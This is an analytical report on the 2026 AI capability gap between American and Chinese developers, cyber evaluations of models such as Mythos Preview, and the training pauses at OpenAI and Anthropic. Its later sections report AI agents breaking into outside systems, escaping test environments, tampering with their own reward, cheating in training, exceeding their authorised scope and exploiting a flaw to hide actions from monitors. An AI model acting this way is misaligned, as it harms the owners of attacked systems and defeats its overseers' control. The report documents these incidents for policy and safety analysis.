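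Most of those 11 points came from agent tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 13% to 67%. It rose only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 23% to 25% on the physics test CritPt. Moonshot's own figures put K3.1 Pro at 38% on a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 63% for Opus 5.5 and 68% for Astra. Franzen concludes that K3.1 Pro improved more at carrying out tasks than at reasoning. A company can make that kind of gain quickly with more post-training, and it raises the score more on an index with many agent tasks than on a broader one.

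News coverage of the gap changed just as quickly. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a score gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. This is probably the same figure as Bloomberg Intelligence's, which came from LiveBench. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware described the Chinese companies as falling behind, with Fable 5.2 at 65 and K3.1 Pro at 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta had models between the two.

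In between, American companies had released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place in mid-November. Artificial Analysis had also revised its tests, and K3.1 Pro's score fell eight points in a month without any announced change to the model. Without a score for Fable 5.2 on the October version, we cannot tell how much of the 18-point gap came from better American models and how much from the new tests.

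### Where the nine-month estimate came from

Tom's Hardware also reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The figure comes from a 25 November report by The Information, which interviewed researchers at Chinese AI companies, founders of data startups and investors. According to one unnamed source, people at DeepSeek estimated that they were three to six months behind the best American models. They thought the gap could grow to nine months if American companies completely blocked distillation, the practice of training on a stronger model's outputs. SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체* summarizes the report in Korean, and its title begins with a Chinese researcher's remark, "We are finished".

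Nine months was therefore a forecast for conditions that did not yet exist. Anthropic and OpenAI had been acting more aggressively against distillation since September, and employees of Chinese companies said that copying the full reasoning of the best American models was becoming almost impossible. But the companies still had teams working on new ways to do it. Tom's Hardware kept the word "may" in its headline but made the estimate look broader than it was, by starting from Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models, which also happened to be three to six months, and citing new American chip restrictions as a second reason for the gap to grow.

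DeepSeek's staff are well placed to know how much their models depend on American ones, so the estimate deserves some weight, but it was made public by a single source, with no published calculation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a higher estimate. It calculated that the United States' advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this calculation to argue that China depends heavily on American progress.

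Estimates of the actual gap in late 2026 were close together.

| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November | DeepSeek's internal estimate, reported by SBS | DeepSeek and the best American models | 3 to 6 months |
| Late November | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Early December | 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and best American models | 6.5 months |
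| 3 December | ChinaTalk | Chinese models and the American frontier | 6 to 7 months |

The last three estimates agree partly because they share data. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch's long-run average of seven months. The figure in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* covers "dozens of AI tests", which suggests it also comes from Epoch's index. A bias in Epoch's method would skew all three in the same direction.

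ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap, its author's personal estimate, because American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do. The total is roughly nine months, which matches DeepSeek's forecast, but ChinaTalk's figure describes the lead that American companies already had internally.

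## Claude Mythos Preview and the gap in cyber capability

These estimates mostly average over many skills, and the lag in one dangerous skill can be different. Cyber capability, the ability to find weaknesses in software and turn them into attacks, has an unusually good public record, partly because Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 over its cyber capability.

### Anthropic's reasons and terms

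Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and declined to put it on general sale. The company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributed the model's skill to its general strength in coding, because a system that can understand and change complex software can also find its faults. It reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about.

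The restricted programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Amazon Web Services offered the model only to organisations on an allow-list and gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it had not released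 commercially, and announced no plan for a commercial release.

In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. On 9 June it also released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that block or limit the model's help in risky areas, and kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says Anthropic developed the Fable models to release abilities like Mythos Preview's more broadly. In late 2026 the company still sold Mythos 5.2 only to vetted security teams and life scientists, at about a third of the original price. Anthropic had limited who could use its strongest models but kept building new ones. Its pauses in training came later and were a separate measure.

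### The 32-step network test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined Mythos Preview in April. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles in a set of short hacking exercises. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025. But each puzzle tests one skill, and a real attack requires many skills in sequence.

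AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first access to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview's unique position lasted a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the end of April, at most 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10 attempts. By then AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

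| Model | Results published | Attempts finished | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | none | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | none | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
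| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models that are close together. If two equally able models had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, a split of 6 to 3 or wider would occur by chance over a third of the time. The test is also easier than a real attack on a well-run company, because the network has no active defenders, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

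Estimates of Anthropic's lead depend on which version of Mythos Preview is measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, or building a working attack on a known weakness. It found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some observers saw no difference between the two companies. The version that Glasswing participants received in April was much stronger. Epoch put it about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5).

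OpenAI matched Anthropic's early version within weeks, but the April version was perhaps four months of ordinary progress ahead of the early one. It is unclear when another company caught up with the April version. By August, two publicly released closed models had finished the network test, in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, though at least one of them may have been Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's lead was also less certain in finding vulnerabilities than in exploiting them. Epoch found no benchmark of discovery that was still hard enough to separate the best models. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer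 saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

### How AISI measured the open-weight lag

Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, AISI treats open-weight models' lag behind closed models as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix their systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months.

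AISI compared open models with earlier closed ones on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from four months earlier, at all four levels. The second test used the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from just under seven months earlier.

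The range of four to seven months is therefore not a margin of error around one measurement. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has few of them. A model may also stall on a network because it lacks a hacking skill or cannot keep to a long plan, and the step count does not show which.

DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the range less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network test, The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. Its lag on that test was therefore longer than seven months, so the headline range describes the best open-weight model better than it describes open-weight models in general.

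AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The apparent narrowing is plausible, but the 2025 figures come from internal tests that AISI has not described in the same detail. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It warned that the new estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 had matched models from February, before those jumps.

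Other estimates from the first half of the year were similar. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, which puts it four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, suggested a lag of five to seven months. An independent study estimated that Z.ai's older GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, according to Jack Clark's summary on the site 4o4 AI. The study used 291 tasks and had ten professional hackers calibrate how long each would take a person.

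When progress is fast, a lead of a few months is a large difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a leader's models can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's can with a four-month lead, and about 2.8 times as long with a seven-month lead. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks were too short to measure the limit of its ability.

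### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which had just taken first place in Arena's ranking for web pages, was the first open-weight model to finish The Last Ones. UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that it finished in 1 of 10 attempts and completed 17 steps on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps completed is more informative, and K3 averaged 17, close to Opus 4.6's 16. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so K3 was about five months behind on this test.

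The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development with 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading American models 76%. The American models gained full control over what the target program runs, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 tasks, and K3 did so on none. Because of how K3 was hosted, the two institutes ran only a selection of their tests and estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what a customer could get from them. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

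The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weaker cyber results. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking for K3 to learn from. If that is right, restricting Mythos Preview made its cyber ability harder to copy. But K3 lags by about five months on the network test, which is no longer than the 4.4 to 5.3 months scaling01 estimates for its lag on the general Epoch index. K3 looks unusually weak at hacking mainly when compared with its high rank on Arena and Artificial Analysis.

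### GLM-5.3 and Epoch's estimate

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Until then, only selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were published.

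By the company's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, and beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench. Epoch had judged in June that the best models were close to CyberGym's ceiling. Fable 5's safeguards may also have lowered its score.

Epoch tested the claim of near-parity on its wider index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model but scored only as high as the closed frontier had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so it matched the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview. This is probably the Epoch estimate for GLM-5.3 that Tom's Hardware repeated in November. If so, it measures cyber ability, not general ability.

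Epoch's index covers more tests than AISI's comparison, but its scores come from tests run under different conditions. When Epoch built the index in June, it took many scores from developers' reports, charts published by AISI and others, and public leaderboards. Some tests count only the first attempt, while one counts a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Epoch also had to estimate the highest possible score on two tests that contain faulty or impossible tasks. Comparing AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 with Epoch's for GLM-5.3 therefore can't show whether the gap grew between June and August.

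GLM-5.3 could still do harm despite being half a year behind. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that the model could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

### How many months the restriction bought

The answer depends on what counts as an equal skill.

| Event | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
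| GPT-5.5 equals the first Mythos Preview result on the network test | by 30 April | under 1 month |
| Anthropic sells a model of similar general ability with safeguards | 9 June | 2 months |
| Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3, which finished the network test once in ten attempts | 27 July | 3.7 months |
| A downloadable model equals the April version on Epoch's index | not by 16 October | more than 6 months |

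The first downloadable model that could sometimes finish the same test arrived within four months, but after six months no downloadable model had matched Mythos Preview's ability. Counting from February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the six months would be almost eight.

Anthropic's restriction accounts for only part of that time. Anthropic never publishes its models' weights, so an open-weight developer would have had to build its own equivalent even if Mythos Preview had gone on general sale in April. The restriction added two months in which the public could not use the model at all, and a longer period in which only vetted customers could use it with fewer safeguards. It may also have slowed competitors by denying them outputs to train on, but nobody has measured that.

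Defenders did use the time to search for vulnerabilities. Epoch found that 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Part of the rise probably came from extra spending on searches, including Anthropic's free credits, so the model's contribution is uncertain. Safeguards on American models also hindered defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models in July, the American models it tried refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

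Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models may last well beyond the six months observed so far. It was about seven months ahead of the closed models' trend, so a model on that trend would have reached its level around November 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the trend, they will reach that level in May or June 2027, 13 or 14 months after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch's range of 3 to 13 months for how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend widens that to between 9 and 20 months. The calculation assumes steady progress by open-weight developers, who could also jump ahead of their trend.

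One later result suggests a faster catch-up. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, found that an open DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks in two simulated network attacks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's Daybreak, a cyber model available only to trusted partners. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, adds that an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The difference in scores doesn't measure the lag in months.

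Meanwhile, the leading closed models have improved further. On 1 December, AISI published results from a harder simulated network, built with stronger protections and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, broke in on every completed run, while July's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. Even so, a follower that matches Mythos Preview in 2027 will have reached a level that the leaders passed long before.

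## The training pauses of 2026

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it gave up sales of a finished model but kept training new ones. From July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some of their training. These pauses are the closest recorded examples of the situation in Yudkowsky's proposition, in which a developer spends calendar time on safety while its rivals continue. Most lasted between eleven days and about a month, and none stopped all of a company's training.

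Both companies acted after their AI agents got into real computer systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three cases because an external evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its 18 August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its engineers used the time to isolate the training environments from the internet, attack them in search of weaknesses and extend monitoring.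 Smaller training runs then continued under stricter rules, but the largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold.

OpenAI had a second reason for caution by then. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI moved Astra work to more secure environments, which delayed a significant number of training and evaluation jobs. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

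OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which doesn't say when the hold began. The large run was on hold for at least ten days, counting from the post of 18 August, and for a month or more if the hold began right after the July attack. Astra went on sale in September. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the delay, so nobody outside the company can say how many weeks later than planned that was.

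OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its frontier research. The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. If monitoring covered all of a project's computing and the project could not add processors, ten days of work would take twelve. That added 20% is less than half of the extra 50% in the Arbital formula, but monitoring is only one of the safety measures, and together they added more.

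Astra behaved better than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running efforts, some of which began in pre-training, so the two-week pause can explain only part of it.

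Less than three weeks after that post, OpenAI paused again because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time, OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning on its frontier models and internal use of them. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began on 20 September, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

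During those days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaws before it resumed training, and that no agent had found an easy way out that it could also hide from the monitors. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

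The September pause therefore lasted only eleven days, but real work was done in it. A company that already had secure environments would not have needed the pause, so the time was partly spent fixing old mistakes.

In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers probably waited only a few weeks longer for a better model than Astra.

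### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes two pauses that followed the July disclosures. The company stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped running its own. Both kinds of evaluation had resumed by the end of August. The outside evaluators had to agree to new rules, such as no internet access by default and a check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed.

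Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These are practice settings with tasks, tools and a rule for giving rewards. During the pause, the company built a classifier to detect escape attempts and adjusted it so that training would not teach models to evade it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until a person could review them. OpenAI had already announced its own pause, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

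The company had made similar stops earlier in the year, before any public incident. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because the model had started to cheat, for example by writing notes to an imagined reviewer in its code comments. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. That month it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

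These delays are the kind Yudkowsky predicted in 2017, when he wrote that a careful team would send changes through more approvals and stop work when it got a strange result. They were much shorter than his formula would suggest for a whole project, but they were for corrections to a process that otherwise kept running.

Anthropic tested whether the environment checks mattered by training a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the spring freeze prevented much, because Anthropic acknowledges some flawed environments still got through and suspects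 they contributed to the July incidents.

The longest delay came in the autumn. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to alignment, security and safeguards. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

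Amodei wrote in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

| Company | What it stopped | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to training environments | From April | About a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After the July attack | Two weeks |
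| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | At least ten days |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Until late August at the latest | About a month or less |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Most reopened by 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
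| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

Nearly all these dates come from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. There is some indirect evidence in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, which told investors that the company had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that something in the schedule changed. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei wrote about it in his November essay.

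### Whether pausing cost either company its rank

Before the pauses, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first two places on both main general indexes. They held them again in late November on the only one of the two with a current ranking.

| Date in 2026 | Index | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | Epoch | 2nd, 0.3 points behind (Claude Fable 5) | 1st (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| 17 July | Artificial Analysis | 1st, 60 points (Claude Fable 5) | 2nd, 59 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
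| September | Epoch | 2nd, 164 points (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1st, 166 points (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 23 October | Artificial Analysis | – | 5th or lower (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Mid to late November | Artificial Analysis | 1st, 65 points (Claude Fable 5.2) | 2nd (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Neither company lost its place for long. Anthropic kept releasing models throughout, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The only visible drop was OpenAI's in October, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took fourth place ahead of Astra. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month but shelved it. That model might have kept OpenAI in the top four, but it has no public scores, and OpenAI was back in second place within a month.

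The comparison is weak evidence that a company can pause without losing ground. The two leading companies paused at about the same time, and if both lose two weeks, neither gains on the other. A fair test would need one of them to pause while the other continued.

Google comes closest to being such a rival. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But Google started from further back, and in late November it was still behind Fable 5.2 on the general index. The coding ranking doesn't show how much of Google's gain came from the others' pauses and how much from its own work.

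The pauses were also partial. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning but continued with smaller runs, and Anthropic closed its riskiest environments but continued most of its research. A developer can often use such a pause to do other work it would have had to do anyway, so it loses less calendar time than the length of the pause.

Timing makes the rankings even less informative. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the public could buy a similar model. If that delay is typical, holding up a training run in August would affect a public release in late November or December. Astra and Opus 5.5 had probably done most of their training before the pauses began. Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training cannot affect any ranking before 2027. Six weeks is almost as long as the median model has stayed in first place since early 2024.

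According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. He has an interest in making the loss sound large, but the estimate is consistent with how quickly OpenAI matched the first published Mythos Preview results. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

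### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic carried out these pauses after withdrawing its promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had committed it to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to control them. Axios reported in August that the company had rolled back this commitment in February. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

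The new condition follows the logic of Yudkowsky's proposition, but Yudkowsky and MIRI concluded that the safe project should first build a large lead, whereas Anthropic decided that it should not bind itself to stop if it had no lead.

Judging by public scores, the condition would seldom have applied in 2026. Anthropic was one point ahead of OpenAI on one index in July and two points behind on the other in September. Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a larger internal lead in the spring, if Amodei's "several-month" figure is right, but outsiders could not have seen it at the time. It is therefore hard to hold a company to a promise with this condition, because the company is best placed to judge whether it has a lead and benefits from concluding that it does not.

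Anthropic has done more than the policy requires. It delayed pre-training its next model in a race where, according to Amodei, American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### Amodei's case for slowing the whole field

In its August post, Anthropic distinguished pacing within one company, where managers choose safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs companies and governments to agree. In September, Amodei argued for pacing across the field in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the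 Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he believes researchers could learn a great deal from current models if they had the time. He wrote that if a slowdown gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment, the slowdown could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

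His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require government help with competition law. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

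Amodei does not want the slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic emphasises chips because it regards computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier models and thinks democracies have a substantial lead in it, as its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* explains.

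In November, Amodei wrote in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. That is about the same as the published estimates or somewhat higher. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He instead proposed a federal law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one.

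An extra year or two is longer than the whole lead he describes. If American companies slowed by that much while Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would run out before the extra time did. The plan therefore depends on slowing China as well, by agreement or by denying it chips and American models' outputs. If China relies on American progress as heavily as the Institute for Progress calculates, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the slowdown.

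Some critics disagree with Amodei about China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is more secure than Amodei allows, especially because he doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further on their own. If he is right, fear of China is a poor reason to reject a longer pause. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI means, in which abilities and for how long. He thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

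A columnist in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and to widen its lead over China at the same time. The column applies a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be and how uncertain the players are that the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The columnist reads Amodei's essay as a plan for that case. In the model, the sprint ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is cut. The model describes an idealised race, but this result suggests that sharing evidence of danger with Beijing could matter more than its brief mention in the essay implies.

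### The replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also promised to let independent evaluators into the company. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported in September.

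Although the companies agreed, they had not settled what they would do. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal, for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become.

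President Trump rejected the slowdown within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", said "whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. The administration later accepted parts of the plan. Amodei credits the administration with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with a White House accord that recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but neither measure limits the speed of development.

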